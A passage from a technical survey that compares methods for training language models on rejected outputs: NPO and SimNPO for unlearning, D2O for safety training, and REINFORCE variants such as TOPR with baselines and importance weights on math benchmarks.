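The ratio in the NPO weight compares the probabilities of whole answers, which are products over all their tokens, so a small change per token can almost eliminate the push. A 50-token answer falls to 1% of its reference probability when each token becomes just 9% less likely. If every token's probability halves, then at β_NPO = 0.1 the weight is 0.97 for a one-token answer, 0.67 for a ten-token answer and 0.06 for a 50-token answer. At β_NPO = 1, it is only 0.002 for ten tokens. Developers therefore have a reason to use small values of β_NPO for text, even though such values look dangerously close to gradient ascent in the three-output example.

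Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO forgets unevenly. On the 5% TOFU task, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half. The gap was wider when they trained a model on only half of the forget set and then used NPO to remove both halves. Forget quality was 0.47 for the unseen half and 0.00 for the memorised half, the only one that needed forgetting. They attribute this to the reference policy. A memorised answer has a high reference probability, so by the time training has lowered its probability to a given level, its weight has faded more than that of an answer that started lower.

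They also found that W stays close to 1 for most answers during the first epoch, so NPO does much of its damage early, while it still resembles gradient ascent.

Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference policy and uses the average probability per token. If p̄ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and b is SimNPO's own exponent, the usual form of the loss is

L_SimNPO = (2/b) · log(1 + p̄^b).

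In SimNPO, the weight on the gradient ascent direction is 2p̄^b/(1 + p̄^b), divided by the number of tokens, where p̄ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Like the weight in unlikelihood training, it depends on the answer's current probability. SimNPO's exponents, typically between 1.5 and 5.5 on TOFU, look much larger than NPO's, mostly because they apply to a per-token probability instead of the whole answer's. For a 50-token answer, b = 2.5 is equivalent to raising the whole answer's probability to the power 0.05.

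With a retain loss in both methods, Fan and colleagues obtained the following results on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, whose utility before unlearning was 0.62.

| Task | Forget quality, NPO | Forget quality, SimNPO | Utility, NPO | Utility, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget 5% | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Forget 10% | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

NPO also produced repetitive text in some examples. Dividing by length seems to account for a good part of SimNPO's advantage. Dividing each answer's gradient by its length made even plain gradient ascent with a retain loss forget much better, although its push does not fade as the output is forgotten.

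Zhou and colleagues got a different result on the 5% task. With a retain loss, SimNPO kept more of Llama-2 7B's utility than NPO, 0.71 against 0.56, but its forget quality was 0.00. Differences in tuning may explain the discrepancy. More generally, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes a severe loss of utility under SimNPO, even with a retain loss, to the lack of any term that controls the distance from the original model. That criticism also applies to NPO, whose reference policy protects the model only by slowing the push. Fan and colleagues found that KL divergence from the original model on TOFU grew at a similar logarithmic rate under both methods.

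### Where NPO stands in later comparisons

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, giving most of them about the same amount of tuning. It added a privacy score, which measures whether an outsider could tell from the model's probabilities that it once trained on the forgotten text. A model can fail this test by forgetting too much, because an unnaturally low probability reveals the earlier training just as an unnaturally high one does. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the combined score is a harmonic mean, so one very low score makes the combined score low too.

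| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

NPO kept almost all of the model's utility but went well past the retrained model in forgetting. This follows naturally from the NPO loss, which is lowest when the correct answers have zero probability. The retrained model still gives those answers some probability, and nothing in the loss stops NPO from going below that level.

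If the combined score leaves out privacy, the ranking reverses, and gradient ascent with a retain loss comes first with 0.87, ahead of NPO with 0.69 and SimNPO with 0.49. Dorna and colleagues tuned every method on forgetting and utility alone, since a developer can't measure privacy without a retrained model. That choice favoured settings that forget too much, so NPO might have scored better on privacy with different settings. The high utility of gradient ascent is surprising given its earlier collapses. The tuning included retain weights of up to 10, which suggests that enough good data can counteract even an unrestrained push.

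In *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested NPO on models that take both images and text. They found NPO relatively stable, but a method that removes selected neurons was better at both forgetting and preserving utility. Their version of NPO used a different reference, a model trained only on the retain set, so the weight starts above 1 and falls to 1 when the two models give the forgotten answer the same probability. This ties the fading to a more sensible level, but the push continues beyond that level and the developer has to train the extra model first.

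Other successors train the model to forget only part of each answer. Most words in a forgotten biography are ordinary ones that the model needs elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT mark the words that carried the unwanted facts. Without a retain loss, applying NPO only to those words raised Llama-2 7B's utility on the 5% task from 0.11 to just 0.21. They then also trained the model to keep predicting the ordinary words, and replaced the probabilities in the loss with logits. Squeezing happens when training raises the logits of other words, and a loss on the logit itself doesn't reward that. With both changes, utility rose to 0.67 with a forget quality of 0.96.

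This is the strongest result here for training without a retain set, but the method isn't quite rejection-only, because the ordinary words serve as good examples. However, on MUSE, the same method without a retain loss left no measurable retained knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also tuned their own method's exponent while leaving β_NPO at 0.1, so the comparison somewhat favours their method.

### How much depends on β_NPO

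Zhang and colleagues varied β_NPO only in small synthetic experiments, where a classifier had to forget 200 examples with two possible labels. As β_NPO shrank, NPO's results approached those of gradient ascent, as expected from the formula. The best values were 1 in one version of the experiment and 10 in the other. For TOFU, they report using 0.1 for the DPO runs but give no value for NPO. Zhou and colleagues describe 0.1 as NPO's default, and Fan and colleagues searched between 0.05 and 0.2. The gap between 10 and 0.1 is about what one would expect when going from a single label to an answer of many tokens, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

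*BLUR* (2025) tests this more directly on a language model. It uses the NPO loss within a different scheme for balancing forgetting against retention, and varies β_NPO for Llama-2 7B on MUSE News. With large values, the model kept its general knowledge but failed to forget. A value of 0.05 achieved both aims, but only at a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵; no setting did at 10⁻⁵. The learning rate and β_NPO both affect how far the model moves in a given number of steps, so a good value for one depends on the other.

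Researchers now usually tune β_NPO together with other settings, such as the retain weight. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tries four values of β_NPO from 0.05 to 1, each with three retain weights. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tunes β_NPO and the learning rate on every benchmark, adds the retain weight on some, and reports the best trade-offs across all the runs. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the published scores give little idea of how NPO would perform with a guessed value. The best value may also depend on the size of the forget set. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), whose method concentrates on informative tokens and has a different temperature setting, small forget sets needed a stronger push than large ones.

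Variation between random seeds also makes the effect of β_NPO hard to measure. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) searched β_NPO values between 0.05 and 0.2, chose 0.1, and ran NPO with five seeds on Llama 3.1 8B. Forget quality ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 in one TOFU setting and from 0.07 to 0.37 in another. With that much variation at a fixed β_NPO, comparing values with one run each could easily favor the wrong value.

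## Distributional dispreference optimization: contrast with the model's own samples

NPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer without giving the model an alternative. Distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), which Duan and colleagues designed for safety training, uses a loss that compares each rejected answer with several alternatives the model wrote for the same prompt. People label only the rejected answers.

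### Noise in the preferred answers

Duan and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of answer pairs with human safety labels, but discarded the preferred answers because too many were harmful. Both answers are unsafe in 47% of the pairs, and only 37% have one safe and one unsafe answer. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one in every pair, so on this data it often favours an unsafe answer. Anthropic-HH has a similar problem. A toxicity classifier flagged 34% of its preferred answers, and GPT-4 judged the preferred answer better in only 34% of pairs.

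They also argue that people recognise bad answers more readily than good ones, so labels on rejected answers should be more reliable. The evidence for this is weaker. Annotators had judged every rejected answer in the training set unsafe on its own, which is clearer than ranking two answers. But the classifier flagged only 47% of those answers, compared with 41% of the whole dataset. It also flagged just 8% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, although people had labelled about 47% of them unsafe. Because the classifier disagrees with people so often, its results are weak evidence about either set of labels.

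A training comparison by Duan and colleagues is more convincing. They ran DPO twice with the same 14,016 rejected answers and measured harmfulness with a reward model on which lower scores are safer. The original model scored 1.36. Training with the human-preferred answers lowered this to −1.02, and training with the model's own answers instead lowered it to −2.97. However, the model had written its answers under safety instructions, and there were eleven per prompt, so cleaner labels aren't the only possible explanation for the larger drop.

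### The loss, term by term

For a prompt x with a rejected answer y_l and K of the model's own answers y₁ … y_K, the loss is

L_D2O = −log σ( (β_D2O/K) · Σ log[π(y_i | x)/π_ref(y_i | x)] − α_D2O · log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

The weight β_D2O sets how strongly training raises the average log-probability of the model's own answers, which replace DPO's chosen answer. The weight α_D2O sets how strongly training lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer. Neither weight multiplies an explicit KL penalty.

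Both weights also affect how quickly the gradient weakens. As in DPO, the gradient is scaled by a factor that starts at one half and shrinks as the gap between the two terms widens. With both weights at 0.1, as in the main experiments, this factor falls to 0.1 once the log-probability of the rejected answer has dropped by 22 relative to that of the model's own answers.

D2O averages the K answers before applying σ, so a single harmful answer among them contributes only 1/K of the push toward higher probability. Because log σ is concave, the D2O loss with equal weights is never higher than the average of K separate DPO losses. Duan and colleagues prove a related bound and present it as a reason for D2O's success, but a lower loss doesn't by itself make a better model.

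### The claimed penalty in both KL directions

Duan and colleagues say that D2O implicitly penalizes both the reverse and the forward KL divergence, which sum to the Jeffreys divergence. They attribute the reverse KL to the term for the model's own answers and the forward KL to the term for the rejected answer. The claim holds only if both terms use the same reference policy. The experiments used the original model for both, but D2O also allows a more harmful reference policy for the model's own answers and a safer one for the rejected answer.

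The derivation treats the reward as a multiple of log[π/π_ref], which is correct for a reverse KL penalty but not for a forward one. With a forward KL penalty of weight c, the best policy is c · π_ref/(λ − r), where r is the reward and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so the reward is linear in π_ref/π rather than in its logarithm.

D2O uses the model's own answers to restrain the policy through forward KL. When these answers are sampled from the reference policy, the average of log[π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)] estimates −KL(π_ref, π), so raising it keeps the policy close to the reference. In that case, a small D2O step on a single prompt moves the logits in the same direction as PMPO with a KL coefficient of β_D2O/α_D2O, which is 1 at the default weights.

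In the three-output example, with C rejected, a ratio of 1 leaves A with 85% and B with 15% by the time C has fallen to 0.0001, compared with about 95% for A under gradient ascent or NPO. D2O therefore reduces the concentration on A without preventing it. In a long enough run, A would still end up with all the probability, although slowly, because the updates weaken over time.

The restraint also depends on the samples coming from a slightly older version of the policy or being written under different instructions. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over answers from the current policy, so such answers would provide no restraint on average.

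### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

Duan and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. They sampled eleven answers to each of the 14,016 prompts and trained for one epoch. Besides the reward model for harmfulness, they used another for helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with Alpaca's. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check for lost abilities.

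| Method | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate over Alpaca | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 1.36 | −11.86 | | 38.61 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.13% | 38.63 |
| Imitating the model's own instructed answers | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.71% | 27.03 |
| DPO, human-preferred answers | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.43% | 38.61 |
| DPO, model's own answers as chosen | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40% | 38.64 |
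| DPO, full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.20% | 37.76 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82% | 38.66 |

D2O had the best harmfulness score and win rate, even against DPO trained on the full dataset of about 300,000 pairs. Both measures favour safety training, because the reward model had learned from labels in the same dataset and the instructions to GPT-4 prioritised harmlessness. D2O also scored highest on a separate reward model for overall quality, which was trained on other data. In a blind test with 200 prompts, two human raters judged D2O's responses more harmless than those of Alpaca and full-data DPO.

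However, helpfulness fell from −11.86 to −13.17. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because refusing to explain how to shoplift is less helpful to the person who asked. The human raters found D2O about as helpful as full-data DPO. Among other models, helpfulness fell slightly in Qwen2-1.5B but rose from −4.02 to −2.16 in Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini had already been through preference training, and D2O barely changed its harmfulness.

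The gradient ascent baseline's harmfulness, helpfulness and MMLU scores all stayed close to their starting values. Duan and colleagues describe this result as catastrophic unlearning, but a collapsed model would have lost much of its general knowledge. The baseline, which follows Yao and colleagues, also trained on good answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It appears to have been so restrained that it learned very little.

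### Sensitivity to the weights and to K

Duan and colleagues varied both weights only over a narrow range. They also tried the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but they don't report D2O's scores at 0.3 or 0.5.

| α_D2O | β_D2O | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −4.27 | −13.17 | −1.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −6.22 | −13.44 | −1.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | −6.16 | −13.57 | −1.56 |
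| 0.05 | 0.15 | −2.26 | −14.60 | −1.67 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | −2.25 | −14.52 | −1.71 |

The paper's third harmfulness score, 6.16, is probably missing a minus sign, because the discussion reports that harmfulness fell. The discussion also reports that changing α_D2O made the model more helpful, which is inconsistent with the scores.

The results show no clear pattern. Raising β_D2O had almost the same effect on harmfulness as lowering it, and with β_D2O at 0.15, raising α_D2O from 0.10 had almost the same effect as lowering it. If the ratio of the weights acted mainly as a KL coefficient, a higher ratio should have kept the model closer to its starting point, yet the highest ratio, 3, produced the lowest helpfulness. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so some of these differences may be noise. No setting caused an obvious collapse, but one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is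 a mild test of stability.

The number of samples, K, had a clearer effect. With K = 1, D2O was already less harmful than DPO but considerably less helpful. Harmlessness and helpfulness both improved as K grew and peaked at K = 9, where D2O beat full-data DPO on both. More samples give a steadier estimate of what the model should keep. But if each answer used a different one of the eleven safety instructions, raising K also brought in more instructions, so the sweep may not isolate the effect of averaging.

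### Removing parts of the method

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82% |
| No new samples during training | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.80% |
| No samples of the model's own | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.32% |
| No safety instructions while sampling | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.81% |

Refreshing the samples during training made almost no difference. Duan and colleagues generated most answers beforehand because sampling new ones was slow. The method they tested is therefore close to using a fixed set of answers from the original model as the contrast.

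Averaging the samples inside the loss mattered more, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Plain DPO on the same data won 52.40% of comparisons. A variant closer to D2O computed a separate loss for each of the K samples and averaged the losses. It won 58.72%, only three points less than D2O.

### Whether DPO without its chosen half causes collapse or cures it

Without the model's own samples, D2O reduces to the NPO loss, up to a constant factor. Duan and colleagues expect this loss to cause the kind of collapse that NPO is meant to prevent. Zhang and colleagues mention D2O as concurrent work with a similar formula but don't test it.

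| | Duan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Safer answers to risky questions | Forgetting invented authors |
| Main rival to the formula | D2O, which adds alternative answers | Gradient ascent |
| Measures | Harmfulness, helpfulness, GPT-4's preference | Similarity to a retrained model, utility on other questions |
| Other good examples | None in the ablation | Retain set in the best runs |

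The results conflict less than the descriptions do. In the safety experiment, the reduced formula scored −0.91 on harmfulness and won 34.32% of comparisons, about the same as DPO with human-preferred answers. Its overall quality score was also better than Alpaca's, at −2.03 against −2.77. The reduced formula did much worse than D2O but didn't collapse, although Duan and colleagues give no MMLU score for it. NPO alone did ruin models in the unlearning runs by Zhou and colleagues, so the formula can fail badly without good examples. The amount of training probably matters. Zhang and colleagues trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate in the D2O experiments.

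Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested both ideas on one task. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, and every method below included a retain loss. Their method, AltPO, runs DPO with the answer to be forgotten as the rejected answer and five invented alternatives as the chosen answers. The model writes these alternatives itself when instructed to change the facts. GPT-4o mini judged whether each unlearned model's answers about the forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question.

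| Method | Forget quality | Utility on other questions | Sensible answers about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00004 | 0.64 | 1% |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 20% |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 86% |

Zhang and colleagues found that NPO is far better than gradient ascent, but it also damages the model's answers to the prompts in the forget set, which is close to what Duan and colleagues feared. The standard utility score doesn't measure this damage because it covers only other prompts. The exact extent is unclear because Mekala and colleagues report 20% for NPO in one table and 52% in another, without explaining the difference. AltPO does much better than NPO with either figure.

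*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives more favourable evidence for NPO. NPO's probing scores stayed positive at successive checkpoints, which the paper interprets as stable progress towards a target even though the loss specifies only what to avoid. A model can progress stably and still answer the forgotten prompts poorly, so this doesn't overturn the comparison with AltPO.

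### How much of D2O is learning from rejections

The safety instructions tell the model, for example, to avoid dangerous, illegal or racist content, or to reply with the empathy of a caring friend or therapist. They are included only when the model generates its samples. Training then pairs those samples with the plain prompts, so the model learns to respond as if the instructions were still there. Writing eleven sentences of instructions takes much less work than writing thousands of answers by hand, but the instructions describe the desired behaviour, which a rejected label never does.

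D2O reached a win rate of 61.82% by using both the instructed answers and the rejected ones. Imitating the instructed answers alone gave 40.71%, and training on the rejected answers alone gave 34.32%. Imitation also lowered the MMLU score by more than eleven points, but it used a learning rate a hundred times higher than D2O's and three epochs instead of one, so the drop may have little to do with the lack of rejected answers. In the unlearning experiment, training on the alternative answers without lowering the probability of the answers to be forgotten kept 95% of answers sensible but left forget quality at practically zero. Forgetting required lowering that probability, and the alternatives kept the model coherent in the process.

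The alternatives don't have to come from the model in training. Mekala and colleagues obtained similar results with alternatives written by a base Llama-2 model that had not been trained on the invented authors. Alternatives seem to work as long as they are plausible answers to the same prompt and lack the fault that training is meant to remove.

D2O without the instructions comes closest to rejection-only training, and it hardly changed the model. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers in 21.81% of comparisons and the original Alpaca's in about 20%, with ties in the rest. This is probably because Alpaca's uninstructed answers were often as harmful as the rejected ones. If the two kinds of answer had the same distribution and equal weights, the upward and downward pushes would cancel on average. PMPO has the same limitation on prompts where the reference policy produces only bad outputs.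 D2O with the instructions avoided it because Alpaca could already write safer answers when told to. An instruction to answer correctly is unlikely to help a model that fails every attempt at a mathematics problem.

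## Reusing old rejected samples: baselines and importance weights instead of a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a problem take a lot of compute to generate, so developers want to train on each batch more than once. The policy has changed by the later passes, and the rejected attempts in the old batch can badly damage the model. Developers can address this without adding a KL penalty to the objective, either by subtracting a lower baseline from the reward or by weighting each sample by how likely the current policy is to produce it. The lower baseline is a KL penalty in another form.

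### REINFORCE on fresh samples and on old ones

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest algorithm of this kind. The policy produces an answer y, the answer earns a reward R(y), and training changes the network's weights in the direction

R(y) · ∇log π(y).

This update is an ordinary imitation step when the reward is +1 and a gradient ascent step on the loss of a rejected output when the reward is −1. Its average over the policy's own samples is the gradient of the expected reward.

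Most versions replace the reward R(y) with R(y) − c, where c is a baseline such as the average reward of several attempts at the same problem. On fresh samples, this makes the update less noisy without changing its average. The average stays the same because probabilities sum to 1, so raising the log-probability of every output in proportion to how often the policy produces it has no net effect.

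Fresh samples also make negative rewards fairly safe. In the three-output example, the rejected output C starts with a probability of 0.2, so a batch of 1,000 fresh samples contains about 200 copies of C at first, but only about one once C's probability has fallen to 0.001. A batch saved from the start still contains all 200, and each copy pushes C's probability down at full strength. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the objective then has no upper bound, as with plain gradient ascent.

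An importance weight corrects the mismatch. The weight of a sample y is π(y)/μ(y), where μ is the policy that generated the batch. In the example, each old copy of C gets a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, so the 200 copies together count as much as one fresh sample.

The importance-weight correction is exact on average but unreliable for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens. For a 500-token answer, the weight is about 145 if each token has become 1% more likely and 0.007 if each has become 1% less likely. A few samples with very large weights can therefore dominate an update.

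### A baseline acts as a KL penalty

On old samples, the baseline no longer averages out. Subtracting c from every reward adds −c · Σ μ(y) · log π(y) to the objective, and apart from a constant this equals c · KL(μ, π). Le Roux and colleagues state the result as their Proposition 3.1. The loss that REINFORCE minimises on old samples is

constant + R⁺ · KL(μ⁺, π) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻, π) − c · KL(μ, π).

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the distributions of the samples with positive and negative rewards, weighted by the size of the reward, and R⁺ and R⁻ are the average positive and negative reward amounts. The R⁺ term pulls the policy towards the good samples, and the R⁻ term pushes it away from the bad ones. If c is negative, the last term is a forward KL penalty with weight −c and the sampling policy as the reference. If c is positive, the term pushes the policy away from all of the sampling policy's responses,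 whatever their reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also concludes that lowering the baseline in GRPO-like methods adds a term that imitates the older policy's responses.

For rejection-only training, let rejected samples have a reward of −1 and all others a reward of 0. R⁺ is then zero, and the objective becomes

−Z · Σ t(y) · log π(y) + c · KL(μ, π),

where Z is again the rejected share and t the distribution of rejected outputs. Dividing by Z gives the PMPO objective with β = −c/Z. The table applies this to the three-output example, where Z is 0.2.

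| Baseline c | Weight on each C sample | Weight on each A or B sample | Equivalent β | Final A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 |

At c = −1, the rejected samples don't contribute to the update, and training imitates only the other samples, as PMPO does when β is 1/Z. At c = −2, training also imitates the rejected samples, but less strongly than the others.

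A constant baseline has an advantage over PMPO's constant β because setting c = −1 makes the equivalent β exactly 1/Z on every prompt, without the developer having to know Z. The drawback is that prompts with few acceptable samples count for less in training.

All of this requires the dataset to include the samples with a reward of 0. With rejected samples alone, neither a baseline nor a PMPO penalty estimated directly from those samples provides information about what the model should keep.

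### Whether a KL penalty wastes the rejected samples

Le Roux and colleagues use their result to argue that early stopping, lower baselines and KL penalties towards the sampling policy all stabilise training by ignoring the negative samples, fully or in part. This limits how much the model can learn before it needs a new batch. They add that a KL penalty slows learning and gives the developer another setting to tune. The table supports their claim that KL penalties ignore negative samples, since the weight on each copy of C goes from −1 to 0 as β rises from 0 to 5.

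Abdolmaleki and colleagues could reply that a label is still used when rejected samples have zero weight, because it determines which samples to leave out. Imitating the rest removes C completely while keeping A and B in proportion. With their default of β = 2 and half of the samples rejected, rejected samples have no net weight on average, yet both the simulated robots and Gemma 2B improved. They could also say that refreshing the reference lets the policy keep moving, and that their penalty covers every possible next token, including ones that no sample contains.

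This reply is weakest for problems on which every attempt fails. If rejected samples have no weight, these problems contribute nothing to training, whereas lowering the probability of the failed attempts at least shifts the model toward other answers.

### TOPR: letting the push on rejected samples fade

Le Roux and colleagues' own method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), uses importance weights only for negative samples. The update for a sample y is

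- R(y) · ∇log π(y) if the reward is zero or positive;
- min(π(y)/μ(y), 1) · R(y) · ∇log π(y) if the reward is negative.

Good answers keep their full weight because an importance weight would be smallest for good answers that had become unlikely, which are the ones whose probability most needs to increase. For rejected answers, the weight is capped at 1 so that an answer that has become much more likely since it was sampled doesn't dominate the update. As a rejected answer becomes less likely, its weight falls towards zero. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this gives the objective an upper bound, and that setting any minimum weight above zero would remove the bound whenever some rewards are negative.

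TOPR treats rejected answers much as NPO does with β_NPO = 1. When an answer's probability has fallen to 10% of its original value, TOPR gives it a weight of 0.10 and NPO gives it 0.18. At 1%, the weights are 0.01 and 0.02. TOPR therefore has the same weakness as NPO when trained on rejected answers alone. In the three-output example, training on C alone with a step size of 1 would take about 1,100 steps to reduce C's probability to 0.0001, twice as many as NPO, and A would still end up with about 95% of the probability.

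The good samples prevent this. If A and B have rewards of +1, TOPR settles at 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, the same as imitating A and B alone. In this simple setting, the rejected samples make C disappear sooner but don't affect the final result. They can matter more in a network, where training usually stops long before it converges and what the model learns from one problem affects its answers to others.

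### TOPR on mathematics problems

The experiments trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. For each of about 7,500 training problems, the model wrote 16 solutions (GSM8K) or 32 (MATH). Correct solutions received a reward of +1 and all others −1. The model then trained on the saved solutions in a single pass, with no baseline or KL penalty. As the model changed, the solutions became steadily more out of date.

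On GSM8K, the methods behaved very differently:

- Naive REINFORCE, which uses neither a baseline nor importance weights, improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer.
- PPO made little progress. It stops learning from a sample once the importance ratio has moved too far from 1 (here, by 0.2), and most samples soon passed that point.
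- DPO, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, improved steadily but ended well below TOPR.
- TOPR improved quickly and did not collapse.

Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but ended up performing substantially worse than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the original model's accuracy. The rejected solutions helped most on problems that the model rarely or never solved.

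Some of this gain comes from learning to present an answer properly. Le Roux and colleagues also used TOPR to train an 8B model to judge other solutions. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, while the share of verdicts a program couldn't read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If unreadable verdicts count as wrong, a little under half of the improvement came from readable formatting. Bad formatting is easy to correct with rejections because almost any change that avoids it is an improvement.

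The experiments also only partly test the criticism of KL penalties. They don't include REINFORCE with a moderate KL penalty, so they don't show that TOPR would beat it. Training on correct solutions alone corresponds to a baseline of −1, the extreme case in which rejected samples have no weight.

Uncapped importance weights did as well as TOPR under the default settings, though the gradients kept growing. In a harder test, Le Roux and colleagues increased the share of incorrect solutions to 60% and raised the limit on gradient size a hundredfold. TOPR still improved on the original model. With uncapped weights, 31% of the solutions contained bad reasoning, compared with 12% before training.

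### The balance of positive and negative samples

In TOPR, the baseline mainly sets how much the correct and incorrect solutions count. With rewards of +1 and −1, a correct solution has a weight of 1 − c and an incorrect one a weight of 1 + c, before any importance weight. If p is the share of correct solutions in the dataset, their effective share is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)].

Le Roux and colleagues built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 solutions each, one with 10% correct and the other with 50%, and varied the baseline c so that the effective share of correct solutions ranged from 1% to 100%. For both datasets, accuracy peaked at an effective share of about 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%. A test on MATH gave a similar optimum. For the 50% dataset, the best baseline was therefore between 0.6 and 0.8, far above the usual choice, the average reward, which was zero.

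So TOPR has a setting to tune, although it isn't called a KL coefficient. Choosing which samples to train on worked slightly better than changing the baseline. Over several rounds of sampling and training, Le Roux and colleagues generated 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the dataset with random incorrect ones. This gave 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The selection helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

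### How high the baseline can go without importance weights

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) appears to give the opposite advice. It studies REINFORCE on old samples without importance weights and recommends a low baseline, which favours the good samples.

For a policy with a separate logit for each output, training to convergence provably never lowers the average reward if the baseline is below the sampling policy's average reward. As the baseline rises towards that average, the final policy gives probability to fewer outputs. When the baseline equals the average, the policy usually collapses onto a single output, which need not be the best one. When the baseline is above the average, the result depends on the initial policy.

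With rewards of −1 and 0, the average reward is −Z, so c must be below −Z. In PMPO's terms, β must be above 1. Abdolmaleki and colleagues observed this boundary in their experiments. For most prompts, it is well below 1/Z, the threshold at which the other outputs keep their proportions. The guarantee covers only the average reward. In the three-output example, the guarantee holds with a baseline of −0.25 because C disappears, but A still takes all of B's probability.

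Arnal and colleagues' condition requires good samples to have more than half of the total weight, whatever the two reward values are. TOPR performed best when good samples had only 10–20% of the weight. The two results are compatible because TOPR's importance weights shrink as the model becomes less likely to produce the rejected answers, so the initial balance overstates how strongly TOPR lowers the probability of those answers later in training.

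The condition may also explain why naive REINFORCE collapsed in the GSM8K experiment. The condition applies to each problem separately, and on every problem where the model failed more than half the time, the average reward was negative, so the baseline of zero was too high. Across all problems, the baseline was below the average reward, which was roughly 0.33 because about a third of the solutions were incorrect.

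Arnal and colleagues illustrated the theory with a choice among 100 options whose rewards ranged from 0 to 1. The sampling policy's average reward was about 0.54. In a single long run, baselines close to 0.54 gave the highest rewards, up to about 0.89, but with a baseline of 0.54 or more, the policy kept only one option. They then refreshed the sampling policy 40 times, with 500 training steps in each round. Baselines of 0.5 or less produced better final policies than 0.525 or 0.54, and with baselines at or above the average reward, the policy never recovered from settling early on one option. Very low baselines avoid this collapse but improve the policy slowly.

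The same pattern appeared when the language models Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B were trained on MATH, with eight attempts per problem, rewards of +1 and −1, and a sampling policy refreshed every 250 steps. The baseline was each group's average reward plus a constant offset. As the offset rose towards zero from below, accuracy on the training problems improved, and test accuracy improved less. At zero, training collapsed near the end of the run, and positive offsets made it collapse sooner. In a repeat with Llama 8B, all seven runs with an offset of zero collapsed, while an offset of −0.1 made training more stable.

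Arnal and colleagues suggest −0.1 as a general precaution. On a problem where half of the attempts fail, this equals a PMPO coefficient of β = 1.1, just above the boundary. In their experiments, the model learned faster with this value than with GRPO and reached higher accuracy, though they say larger experiments are necessary.

When every attempt at a problem fails, the group average is −1. With the offset, each wrong solution then gets a weight of −1 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.1, so training makes it slightly more likely. This happens because, when no better attempt is available, the KL penalty pulls the policy back to what it did before.

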